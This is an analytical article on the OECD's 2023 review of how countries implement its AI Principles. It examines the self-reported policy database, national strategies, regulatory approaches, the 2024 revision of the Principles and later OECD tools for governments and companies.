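# The OECD's 2023 review of how countries implement its AI Principles

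## The Principles, the report and the database behind it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body, founded in 1961, through which 38 member countries compare their policies and agree on common standards. In May 2019 its Council adopted ten principles on artificial intelligence, the first AI standard agreed between governments. Its October 2023 report, *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, reviewed what countries had done to put those principles into practice. The evidence came from policies that governments had themselves reported to an OECD database. How far readers can rely on it depends on what the Principles recommend and how policies enter the database.

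The Principles are an OECD Recommendation, which, unlike an OECD Decision, is not legally binding. According to the notes published with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), practice gives Recommendations "great moral force", and countries that sign up should do their utmost to implement them in full. A member that does not intend to do so usually abstains when the Council adopts the text. The notes in the 2026 edition are slightly softer, describing a political commitment and an expectation that countries will do their best. Because a country that signs up and then does little breaks no law, any pressure to act has to come from other governments, which need to know what each country has done.

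Countries that sign up are called Adherents, and they need not belong to the OECD. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first 42 as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. By December 2023 there were 46 Adherents: the 38 members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. After the Council revised the text in 2024, the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* put the number of endorsing jurisdictions at 47, including the European Union. The Principles have had some reach beyond this group, since in June 2019 G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from them.

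### The ten Principles in their 2019 wording

The first five Principles set out values and mostly address "AI actors", the organisations and people who play an active part in an AI system's life cycle, including those who deploy or operate one.

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards results that are good for people and the planet, such as smaller inequalities and a healthier environment.
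- 1.2, human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, equality and labour rights, and should build in safeguards such as room for a human to decide.
- 1.3, transparency and explainability: AI actors should let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should give those it affects enough plain information to understand a result and contest it.
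- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks throughout a system's life.
- 1.5, accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper working of AI systems and for respecting the other four values, each according to its role.

The other five are recommendations to governments.

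- 2.1, investing in AI research and development: governments should consider long-term public investment in research and in open datasets, and encourage private investment in both.
- 2.2, fostering a digital ecosystem for AI: governments should foster access to the technology and infrastructure that AI needs, and to ways of sharing data and knowledge safely.
- 2.3, shaping an enabling policy environment for AI: governments should ease the move from laboratory to use, consider controlled settings for trying systems out, and adapt their rules where appropriate.
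- 2.4, building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation: governments should equip people with the skills to use AI and see that workers whose jobs change get training and support.
- 2.5, international co-operation for trustworthy AI: governments should work together on the Principles, on technical standards and on comparable measurements, and should gather evidence of progress in implementation.

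It is hard to judge whether a country has complied with the Principles, because much of the text is qualified by "should consider" and "as appropriate". A government that considers funding open datasets and decides against it has, on a literal reading, met part of principle 2.1. Compliance with the five values is also hard to judge because they concern the conduct of companies, public agencies and anyone else who builds or runs AI. A government can follow the values in its own use of AI, but it can only encourage or require others to do so. Twenty national guidelines on transparency would be good evidence that governments care about transparency, but much weaker evidence that people can now find out why an AI system turned them down.

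### From adoption to the 2023 report

In the Recommendation, the Council instructed its committee for digital policy to report on implementation within five years of adoption, by May 2024. The OECD published two reports of its own before that deadline.

The first report, *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021), came out in June 2021 and dealt only with the five recommendations to governments. It drew on the policy database and on a working group of experts that heard 24 case studies in online meetings. Officials from Singapore, the United Kingdom, Germany, Korea, Chile, Egypt and elsewhere presented their countries' policies, and the group discussed what had gone well and what had been difficult. The report is largely a collection of good practice.

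The OECD (2023) issued its report on 27 October 2023 as the third of its Artificial Intelligence Papers. The report gives policy examples for each of the ten Principles and covers initiatives that countries had reported by May 2023. It also surveys national AI strategies (government-wide plans for developing, using and governing AI), the bodies that oversee them, and how countries were regulating AI. The OECD's stated aim in giving the examples was to help policymakers learn from one another. That is more modest than auditing compliance, and it is fair to judge the method with that in mind.

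The formal review, a Council report (OECD, 2024), followed in April 2024, in time for the ministers' meeting in May. It used the same database, updated to January 2024, and added a questionnaire to governments. It also gives the fullest account of how the OECD collects its data.

### How a policy becomes a data point

In 2020 the OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, the website that hosts the database. Each participating country can appoint one or more national contact points, the officials who report its AI policies. Twice a year the OECD invites them to fill in a structured online survey or update existing entries. The OECD sets out the survey's questions in guidance it last updated on 15 February 2023, three months before the cut-off for the 2023 report.

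The three main questions cover the bodies that co-ordinate AI policy across government, policies that implement the five recommendations to governments, and regulatory and legislative initiatives on ethical problems such as fairness, transparency and safety. Under each question, the contact point enters policy initiatives one at a time. An initiative can be a national strategy or a single grant scheme. It has to concern AI in some way, so a data protection law qualifies only if it mentions automated decision-making.

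For each initiative, the contact point then picks at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as "Emerging AI-related regulation", or the closest match if none fits exactly. Further questions cover the initiative's budget, the groups it targets, any private funding, whether anyone has evaluated it, and which of the OECD AI Principles it addresses. Contact points who cannot answer a mandatory question may leave it blank and tell the OECD. The OECD uses the finished entries to count initiatives by Principle and choose examples to write up.

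An official of the government that made a policy normally decides whether it addresses a Principle such as accountability. Officials know of small programmes that an outsider would miss, and they can describe them without a language barrier. But they also have some reason to be generous in linking their policies to Principles that their country has promised to implement. The number of entries also depends on how diligent officials are and how finely they divide their programmes. One contact point might enter a research programme as a single initiative, while another might enter its eight parts separately.

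The links to Principles also make the totals easy to misread, because some initiatives appear to be counted under more than one Principle. In January 2024 the database held 850 initiatives from Adherents and the European Union. The OECD counted about 290 initiatives from Adherents under Principle 2.1 (research) and 400 under Principle 2.2 (the digital ecosystem). If each initiative belonged to only one Principle, these two would account for 690 of the 850, leaving 160 for the other eight. Principle 1.1 would take up at least 130 of those, because it had over 300 initiatives in the database as a whole and only 170 of all the entries came from anyone other than Adherents and the EU. About 30 entries would remain for safety, accountability, regulation, skills and three other Principles combined.

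That cannot be right, because Adherents had 41 national AI strategies in the database and most of these, on the OECD's own mapping, cover all five recommendations to governments. Each of those strategies is one initiative but is counted five times, once under each recommendation. The sum of the counts is therefore the number of links between policies and Principles, which is larger than the number of policies by an unknown margin. Comparing the counts is also risky, because a strategy with a section on data counts as much as a programme to build a supercomputer. The 400 initiatives under Principle 2.2 range from national strategies to AI measures against COVID-19.

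### What the design can and cannot show

A database entry is decent evidence that a policy exists and of what kind it is, though outside researchers have found faults in some entries. That may be enough for a policymaker looking for a model to copy. But implementation ordinarily means more than having a policy, and the survey provides little evidence about the rest.

The survey has a field for a policy's budget, but a budget is a plan and doesn't show whether the government carried the policy out. In its 2024 Council report, the OECD conceded that information on public funding of AI research "remains imprecise and difficult to compare". Some of the American sums it gave as examples were amounts the government had requested or proposed, which don't show how much money reached laboratories.

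It is harder still to tell whether the policy worked. The survey records whether an initiative has been evaluated, but the evaluation may not have been favourable. The OECD also described monitoring and evaluation of national strategies as still rare. Its later *AI Policy Toolkit*, which helps governments find gaps in their policies, separates the actions a government has put in place from their results, such as investment and research output. For results, it refers users to a separate index, which the OECD (2026) published in February 2026.

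A policy can fit a Principle without having been influenced by it. Canada and Finland had national AI strategies as early as 2017, and Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed in 2018, all before the Principles existed. The OECD's 2024 Council report includes among its examples for Principle 1.3 a French law that requires transparency about the algorithms government uses, but that law dates from 2016, three years before the Council adopted the Principles. The case for influence is stronger where governments state that they drew on the Principles, as Italy, Lithuania, Korea and Türkiye did for their strategies, although this relies on the governments' own accounts. For most entries, the safest reading is that the policy is consistent with the Principle.

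The OECD has at times gone further, writing in the 2024 Council report that the "wealth of policy initiatives" demonstrates Adherents' commitment to implementing the Principles. The number of initiatives shows that governments are busy with AI, but they might have been nearly as busy without the Recommendation, and the database contains no comparison that would settle this.

### Growth, and the move to the Policy Navigator

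Galindo, Perset and Sheeka (2021), in *An overview of national AI strategies and policies*, counted over 620 policies in the database, from more than 60 countries and the EU. The database held over 800 policies from 69 countries, including the EU, by February 2023, and 1,020 from 70 jurisdictions by January 2024. The 2023 report had a cut-off in May 2023, so the collection it rests on held between 800 and 1,020 policies.

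Most of this growth came from more entries per jurisdiction, up from about ten in 2021 to between fourteen and fifteen in January 2024. Some of the additions will be new policies, but others may be old ones that a contact point had not entered before, and the totals do not separate the two. The count then levelled off. In March 2025 the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), the database's web page, still reported over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU.

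On 10 July 2025 the OECD announced a replacement, the Policy Navigator, also called the Global AI Initiatives Navigator or GAIIN. The OECD said it held over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations at launch, and by 2026 the total had passed 2,000. Coverage changed along with the platform, so the jump from earlier totals in 2025 is a poor measure of how much new policy governments made that year.

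According to the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), OECD analysts and the contact points of countries and intergovernmental organisations can add entries to the Navigator, and they also vet the collection. Countries can submit new or updated initiatives through an online form. Everyone else can only write to the OECD to suggest missing initiatives (OECD, 2025). Entries can also include a short editing history. The Navigator's entry about itself, for instance, lists a national contact point as its author in July 2025 and an OECD analyst as its last editor that December. Readers can therefore see whether a description came from the government concerned or from the OECD.

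## What governments reported: strategies, public bodies, laws and policy examples

National AI strategies went from rare to common in about six years. *OECD Finds Countries Making Progress Implementing AI Principles, But Challenges Remain*, a summary of the 2023 report in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, names only three countries that had a strategy in 2017: Canada, Finland and Japan (other accounts date Japan's to 2018). By 2023 the OECD had catalogued more than 50 strategies across the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

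According to the OECD's Council report, 41 of the 46 Adherents had a national strategy by January 2024, and three more were developing one. Because most Adherents had one, knowing that a country has a strategy is little help in comparing it with the others. The strategy's contents and what the government did next are more useful for that.

The strategies are fairly similar in content. According to ComplexDiscovery, they focus on research, the digital infrastructure that AI needs, AI's effects on jobs and society, and monitoring whether policies work. The OECD found in 2024 that most also address inclusive growth and human-centred values, and that research and skills are among the top priorities.

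A strategy can have a long chapter on skills and still leave out much of what Principle 2.4 recommends, because the Principle also asks governments to support workers whose jobs change. Adherents had reported over 200 initiatives under that Principle by January 2024. Most were education and training schemes, many of them for people who will build AI systems. The OECD found limited efforts to track AI's effect on the labour market or to help workers through the change. It also said countries still needed training for people who will work with AI without building it, and for low-skilled workers in particular.

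### Who runs AI policy

The OECD had found a range of arrangements in its 2021 report. As Digital Watch's *OECD issues report on state of implementation of AI principles* put it, some governments gave the job to an existing ministry and others created new bodies for it. The OECD's 2024 examples fill in the range:

- **A new co-ordinating office.** The United Kingdom founded an Office for AI inside its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
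- **Existing ministries.** In Israel, the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology and the Ministry of Justice wrote the 2022 draft policy on AI regulation and ethics.
- **A committee across government.** Brazil set up a Governance Committee to oversee its AI strategy.
- **An expert advisory group.** France has a national consultative committee on digital ethics and AI.
- **An observatory.** Canada has one to monitor and evaluate how its strategy is going.

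These models do different jobs, so they are not really rivals. An office or a committee co-ordinates, an advisory group gives opinions that ministers can ignore, and an observatory checks results. Canada has both an advisory council and an observatory. Choosing between an office, a committee and an advisory group is harder. An office has its own staff but has to persuade other departments, while a committee can include the departments that hold the budgets but relies on people with other jobs. The Council report describes these arrangements but doesn't compare how well they work, so it shows a government what others have chosen without giving it much help in deciding which to copy.

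Observatories like Canada's were still unusual in 2024, and the OECD expected monitoring to spread as strategies reached later stages. Being at an early stage is a reasonable excuse for not monitoring if a country published its first strategy in 2022, but it is less convincing for countries that published theirs in 2017 or 2018 and had had about six years to find out whether their plans were working.

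Some governments were also setting up bodies to supervise the people who build and use AI. The Netherlands put an algorithm unit inside its Data Protection Authority to improve oversight across all sectors. Spain announced a separate agency to supervise AI in December 2022, but the agency still had no statutes or governing body when the OECD completed its report in May 2023. Spain approved the statutes that August and appointed the governing body in December 2023.

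### Ethics guidelines and sandboxes

The OECD looked at ethics frameworks, regulatory sandboxes and AI-specific regulation in its survey of how countries try to make AI trustworthy. Many countries had an ethics framework by 2023, and the OECD's examples include Australia, Colombia, Hungary and Egypt. Belgium has an online self-assessment tool for its public sector. Ethics frameworks make much the same recommendations as the OECD AI Principles and, like them, are not legally binding.

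Korea took this approach further than most. It published national AI ethics guidelines in December 2020, a self-assessment checklist in February 2022, and more detailed guidance with sector-specific examples in April 2023. By then, Korean companies could check their AI systems against fairly specific questions, but the guidelines did not require them to.

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority lets firms test new products under supervision to see how existing or planned rules apply. Norway's Data Protection Authority has run one since 2020, and Germany adopted a strategy for sandboxes in 2019. The Norwegian scheme deals mainly with existing rules. A firm with a new AI product can work out with the regulator how to comply with data protection law.

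Spain used its sandbox partly to test the law itself, which is rarer and arguably more useful to other governments. It created the scheme with the European Commission in 2022 as the first pilot for the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. The plan was to test real AI applications against the draft rules, assess how well both worked, and suggest changes to the rules or guidance to accompany them.

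### One law for every sector

The European Union, Canada and Brazil each proposed a single AI law that would apply across the economy. All three drafts sorted AI systems by the harm they could do and put the heaviest duties on the most dangerous.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act sorts systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and bans those whose risk is "unacceptable". Before "high-risk" systems reach the market, providers must put them through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Providers must also monitor these systems afterwards. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill from 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems. It would also have created an AI and Data Commissioner, according to the slides *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (Sheehan and Perset,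 2024). Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 combined risk classes with rules on civil liability, a supervisory authority and regulatory sandboxes.

None of the three was binding in May 2023, and their later histories differ considerably. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, and it is now in force, with duties starting in stages. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

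Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new government appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister after the April 2025 election. In September, he opened a 30-day consultation in which more than 11,000 Canadians took part. This led to a new national strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026.

Canada's national AI strategy includes plans for some legislation but is not a substitute for it. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists modern privacy and online safety laws among the strategy's aims. Karadeglija (2026), in *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust*, reported plans for legislation on chatbot safety and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to decide what each customer pays. Riehl (2026), in *Canada's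 AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, noted that the strategy disclosed little about the new privacy rules, and Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* quoted Conservatives and independent experts who found the 50-page document "very short on details". This evidence suggests that Canada has moved from one broad AI law towards narrower laws on particular harms, but has not yet said what they will require.

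In its 2024 Council report, the OECD used Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as an example under Principles 1.2 (fairness), 1.3 (transparency), 1.5 (accountability) and 2.3 (the policy environment). All four lost that example when the bill lapsed. The reporting had been accurate, since a draft law is a real policy initiative, but a draft can count towards implementation for years without ever becoming law.

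Brazil has moved slowly on AI legislation. Sheehan and Perset's slides, marked as draft and illustrative, still listed a 2022 text meant to replace three older bills, although senators had introduced Bill 2338 in 2023. The Senate passed that bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

### Leaving AI to each sector's regulator

The United Kingdom, Israel and the United States preferred to work through existing regulators. The UK government's 2023 white paper set out principles for all sectors, based on the OECD's, and left each regulator to apply them in its field. Sheehan and Perset name the competition, communications and financial authorities among those involved. The principles were non-binding, and that was still the UK's approach in early 2024. Israel's 2022 draft similarly combined non-binding ethical principles for everyone with sector-by-sector regulation according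 to risk.

The United States published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, which set out five nonbinding principles. Older, binding laws also applied to AI. For example, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which dates from 1914, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, including using AI to deceive customers. According to the law firm White & Case, existing regulators do most of the enforcement in the United States, with state attorneys general applying state AI laws and federal agencies acting where AI falls within their remit.

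Whether an approach is cross-sector or sectoral does not determine whether its rules are binding. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission could already sue a company over its use of AI, while the cross-sector bills had not yet become law. ComplexDiscovery groups China, which is not an Adherent, with the United States as a country that prefers sectoral oversight, yet China had adopted specific rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021.

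A cross-sector law gives every company the same duties and covers uses that no existing regulator oversees, but it takes years to pass and, as in Canada, may not pass at all. Existing regulators can act at once, but some AI systems will fall outside all of their remits. For companies that operate in several countries, the bigger problem may be that governments have chosen different approaches. Sheehan and Perset warned of legal complexity and high costs for businesses if national rules diverge. White & Case judged that international principles such as the OECD's, which should in theory limit this divergence, do not seem to have worked in practice.

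### An example for each Principle

The examples below for Principles 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 appear in ComplexDiscovery's summary of the 2023 report, and the rest come from the OECD's 2024 Council report.

| Principle | Example | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Well-being | Germany funds projects that apply AI to environmental problems, such as running railways better and cutting greenhouse gases | No, it offers funding |
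| 1.2 Fairness | Dutch public authorities assess how the algorithms they use affect fundamental rights | Public authorities: the OECD called the assessment mandatory in 2024 |
| 1.3 Transparency | Amsterdam and Helsinki publish registers of the algorithms their city governments use | No, the cities publish by choice |
| 1.4 Safety | Canadian federal institutions complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch an automated decision system | Yes, federal institutions |
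| 1.5 Accountability | The EU's AI Act makes providers keep up-to-date documents showing that their systems work properly | Nobody in May 2023, when it was a draft; it has since become law |
| 2.1 Research | France allocated €445 million to its national AI research programme for 2018–2022 | No, it is spending |
| 2.2 Digital ecosystem | Denmark's Gigaword Project supports language models in Danish | No |
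| 2.3 Policy environment | Norway's Data Protection Authority runs a regulatory sandbox | No, firms choose to take part |
| 2.4 Skills | Australia and industry jointly fund PhD scholarships in AI | No |
| 2.5 Co-operation | Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement in 2020 that aims, among other things, to promote safe and responsible AI | The three governments, though on AI it mostly sets an aim |

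Most of the examples for the five recommendations to governments are not binding, which is unsurprising because those Principles are largely about spending money and building things. Binding rules matter more for the five values, which concern how people build and use AI. The Dutch and Canadian examples for those values apply only to public bodies. A government can much more easily give orders to its own departments than pass a law for private companies.

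The Canadian assessment is probably the best evidence of implementation in the table. It applies to any automated system that a federal institution plans to use to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. The institution must publish the assessment before launch, so outsiders can check whether it complied. The city registers have a similar advantage. Outsiders can't check compliance with an ethics guideline this way, because a company can follow or ignore it without leaving any public trace.

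By 2023, governments had made some binding rules for private companies, mostly on particular uses of AI. Spain's "Rider Law" of 2021 requires transparency about AI systems that influence working conditions or decide who gets or keeps a job. In France, Germany and Italy, employers need the agreement of workers' representatives before they use digital technology, including AI, to monitor staff. Austria, the 2023 report's example for Principle 1.4, regulates self-driving vehicles on public roads, and Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom have also passed or amended laws on them. These rules came before the broad AI laws, perhaps because legislatures can agree more easily on rules for driverless cars than on rules for AI in general.

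Under Principle 2.2, governments seem to have started building computing capacity before measuring how much they needed. By January 2024, half of the Adherents had reported policies on computing power for AI, including supercomputers in Finland and Portugal and support for chip makers in Korea and the United States. Few had worked out how much computing capacity their country had or would need, and the OECD's two examples are a Canadian assessment from 2020 and a British one from 2023. On data, only 59% of OECD countries had a public-sector strategy or something similar.

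The OECD's overall verdicts do not reflect this unevenness. The Council report uses the same sentence for every Principle from 1.1 to 2.4, "Evidence indicates progress by Adherents in implementing", followed by the Principle's name. Principle 2.4 is the only one for which it adds that more needs to be done. The evidence varies a lot. For research, the report lists many institutes that governments have founded or funded. Traceability, which was then part of Principle 1.4, means keeping records that let others reconstruct how a system reached a result. The examples for it are a Turkish data dictionary still in preparation and an American presidential memorandum on access to federal data, models and computing.

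## Generative AI, the questionnaires to governments and the revised Principles

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the data behind the 2023 report stop six months later. Few governments can write a policy on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or other content) in six months, let alone carry it out. The report's abstract does not mention generative AI. The OECD's list of its own work on the subject, in the 2024 Council report, includes three other publications from 2023 but not this one. The 2023 report mostly records AI policy from before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of how governments responded to generative AI.

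In August 2023, the US Copyright Office asked the public for facts and views on copyright and generative AI. By early 2024, the EU's AI Act was nearly final, and its text required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they had used for training.

### The G7 questionnaire

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Hiroshima in May 2023. They wanted to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI", as RTÉ reported, and told their ministers to set up talks called the Hiroshima AI process. They suggested that the talks cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

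The OECD ran the stocktaking by sending a questionnaire to G7 members. It published the results on 7 September 2023 in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), describing them as a snapshot of the first half of that year. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI, 2025) lists lack of transparency, disinformation and intellectual property among the report's key areas of concern. All three had been on the G7 leaders' list in May, so the exercise seems to have confirmed the group's agenda more than it changed it.

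The exercise covered only the G7 countries and the EU, a small and rich part of the OECD AI Principles' membership. The report became the first of four parts of the policy framework that G7 ministers agreed in December 2023. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the other three as guiding principles, a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and joint projects.

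### What governments told the OECD in December 2023

In December 2023, the OECD sent a second questionnaire, this time to delegates of its Working Party on AI Governance, the group of national officials that handles AI there. The OECD asked them what made the Principles hard to implement, whether they were still relevant, and what governments had done to publicise them. It also reused the G7 questions about opportunities and risks, in which officials picked five items from a ready-made list. Answers picked from a list are easy to count, but they can't show what officials would have named unprompted.

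Most of the governments that answered were positive about the Principles, and a few were neutral. The governments' main difficulty was turning high-level values into practical measures. For example, an official who buys software for a welfare agency may agree that it should be fair, but still needs to know which test for bias to run and what result is acceptable. Governments also reported limited technical knowledge and too few resources to develop policies and invest.

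Several respondents said that the Principles may not be enough to deal with AI's risks without further measures such as regulation. One wanted more work on whether the Principles are effective, particularly against the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It also called for more technical standards and more ways to check that systems meet them.

The top opportunity was productivity, closely followed by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. The top risks were cybersecurity threats and disinformation, and many respondents also chose bias and safety.

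These rankings rest on few answers. Of the 46 Adherents, 17 (37%) are counted in the chart of opportunities and 7 (15%) in the chart of risks. The OECD wrote that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks, but it can only have meant most of those who answered. Respondents would be a minority even if the 7 is a misprint for 17, which it may be, because the notes under the two charts are otherwise almost identical and the document elsewhere refers readers to a chart it doesn't contain.

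The OECD summarised the answers about implementation with words such as "some" and "several" and gave no numbers, so it is unclear how many governments struggled to put the values into practice. A shortage of expertise could also be more common than the answers received suggest, because governments with very few people working on AI are probably more likely to have this problem and less likely to fill in a questionnaire.

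The respondents were also judging their own work, since they represented governments that had promised to implement the Principles and their working party prepared the Council report. This is a good reason to discount their praise, but their complaints are more credible because officials gain little by admitting that their government is struggling.

Later interviews support the main complaint. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes 14 sessions held in early 2026 with government officials and staff of development agencies. Participants generally found it straightforward to match national plans to the Principles, but across regions they found it harder to turn a strategy into concrete action than to write one. An official can therefore fill in the part of the database survey that links a policy to a Principle and still not know what the government should do next.

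### A verdict of progress on every Principle

In the Council report, the OECD found "progress" across all ten Principles, but it did not say how much would have been enough or what it would have counted as failure.

The verdict was close to certain before the review began. A Principle could probably have failed only if Adherents had reported almost nothing new under it in five years. That was very unlikely for the five recommendations to governments, because most national strategies covered all five, and ethics guidelines covered the values-based Principles in much the same way.

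It is probably also true, since many countries had little AI policy in 2019. But readers learn little from a verdict that could hardly have come out otherwise. The OECD could have set a harder test by asking what share of Adherents require public bodies to publish impact assessments for their AI systems, and deciding in advance what share would be disappointing. It did have a few figures of this kind, such as the share of its members with a public-sector data strategy. That figure appears under Principle 2.2, but the OECD's verdict on that principle was the same as on the others.

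### The new definition of an AI system

The review was more useful as a check on the text of the Principles, which the OECD changed twice. On 8 November 2023, twelve days after the 2023 report came out, the Council adopted a new definition of an AI system. It covers any machine-based system that works out from its input what outputs to produce. Those outputs can be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, and can affect the physical world or a virtual one.

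The OECD included "content" to make clear that the Principles apply to generative AI. The new wording also allows for implicit objectives, which suits a chatbot that learned much of its behaviour from training data rather than from a goal someone wrote down. The OECD also added that some systems keep adapting after people start using them.

According to the Council report, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the updated definition. This is better evidence of influence than most of the policy database, because anyone can compare the wording and the dates. The influence is limited, though, because a definition settles which systems a law covers but not what their makers have to do.

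### What ministers changed in May 2024

The Council report, dated 24 April 2024, called the Principles "fit for purpose overall" but proposed updates. Ministers adopted a revised text on 3 May.

| Subject | 2019 text | Proposal in the Council report | Text adopted in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | Nothing specific | Name the problem in Principle 1.2, and add mechanisms to protect "information integrity" to 1.4 | Both, with respect for freedom of expression as a condition. The mechanisms apply only "where technically feasible" |
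| Misuse | Systems should stay safe under foreseeable misuse (1.4) | Add safeguards to 1.2 against use outside the intended purpose and against deliberate or accidental misuse | The same, in a way "appropriate to the context" |
| Harmful systems | Nothing on overriding or retiring them | Add mechanisms to 1.4 for overriding, repairing or retiring systems that risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways | The same, but "as appropriate", and people should be able to retire systems "safely" |
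| Traceability and risk management | Part of 1.4, on safety | Move both to 1.5, on accountability, and add responsible business conduct and risks to labour and intellectual property rights | Moved, with these additions |

Ministers accepted nearly all of the report's proposals in substance, but the text they adopted has more qualifications. These may have come from the OECD's digital policy committee, which had also drafted revisions for the ministers.

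The condition about free expression is probably the most important. According to the Council report, reliable information helps to protect freedom of expression. In the adopted text, freedom of expression also limits what anyone may do about misinformation. A government that orders platforms to remove false AI-generated posts could meet the requirement to address misinformation but breach the condition about free expression.

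The provision on harmful systems followed discussions about humans losing control of AI, notably at the United Kingdom's AI safety summit in November 2023. In its background notes, the OECD describes people overriding or retiring such systems "by human interaction". Those words are not in the Principle itself, so an automatic shutdown would arguably satisfy it.

The OECD moved traceability and risk management from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5 because it had concluded that they matter for all five values, not only for safety. The move makes sense, but it complicates counting policies by Principle. For example, the Council report lists Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment under Principle 1.4, but it now fits better under 1.5. If the number of safety policies falls after 2024, the reason could be that officials relabelled them.

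Principle 1.3, on transparency, changed more subtly. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI system were to be able to challenge the result using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 text covers more information, including where the data came from and what the system can and can't do, but AI actors now need to give the plain explanation only "where feasible and useful". They should still provide enough information for a challenge, but it no longer has to be plain. Under the new wording, someone whom a bank's AI system turns down for a loan might get more information, or might be told that an explanation was not feasible.

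Some governments had suggested tailoring the Principles to different types of AI, or checking whether they work for frontier models. The revised text has no separate provisions for such models. The next formal report on implementation is due by May 2029, and after that the OECD must produce one only every ten years.

### The toolkit for governments

In the December 2023 questionnaire, governments asked the OECD for detailed guidance, training for policymakers, help with drafting, and more examples of what had worked elsewhere. Some also wanted benchmarking and regular monitoring.

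The main response was the AI Policy Toolkit, which began as a Costa Rican initiative. At a forum in June 2025, Marlon Avalos of Costa Rica said that many developing countries lack the tools to turn the Principles into policies, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD then held four workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, and released a first version on 2 June 2026. It still labels the Toolkit a beta.

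An official starts with a questionnaire on six policy areas, such as data, computing power and skills. For each possible measure, the official answers "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". The Toolkit then offers up to ten examples from around the world for each gap, and up to three from the official's region. Three AI models check each example for relevance, and OECD analysts review the doubtful cases.

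Most of these examples come from the OECD's Policy Navigator, the successor to the database behind the 2023 report. Its main weakness is that the OECD does not vet entries for effectiveness, so an official can find out what Chile did about a problem but not whether it worked. Factsheets are meant to explain how to carry out each kind of policy, but the OECD had not published them when it described the first version. Governments arguably needed these most, given what they had said about moving from values to practice.

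The first version also leaves a policy priority out of the questionnaire if the OECD has no relevant example for it. A government can therefore use the Toolkit to see where it lags behind others, but not what every government has neglected. This is a drawback because the technology keeps creating new problems. The OECD does publish a list of the missing priorities, so officials can look them up.

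The OECD designed the Toolkit not to score or rank countries, as workshop participants had asked, so it won't supply the benchmarking that some governments wanted in 2023. The announcement published by the OECD (2026) includes the expectation that, within a year, there will be concrete cases of countries the Toolkit has moved "from principle to practice", which provides a rough test of whether it succeeds.

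Governments had also asked for guidance on due diligence, the checks a company makes to find and deal with harm it might cause. The OECD published this guidance in February 2026. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil-society group OECD Watch criticises the guidance for failing to identify many human and environmental risks, but calls it a useful resource.

### The reporting framework for companies

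The Toolkit is for governments, but the five values mostly concern the conduct of those who build and use AI. The Hiroshima reporting framework collects evidence from some of them. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that the G7 asked the OECD in 2024 to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct. After a pilot with 20 organisations in 10 countries, the OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

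Companies answer questions based on the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes their reports. Japan's communications ministry (MIC, 2024) listed seven parts in the original questionnaire, including how a company identifies risks, handles incidents, and helps people recognise AI-generated content. The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

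These reports contain information that a database of government policies can't provide, but companies describe their own practices, and because participation is voluntary, those with the most to hide can decline. The OECD has stressed that it neither endorses nor certifies the companies it lists, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* noted. The questions also follow the G7 code, so the answers are only indirect evidence about the OECD AI Principles.

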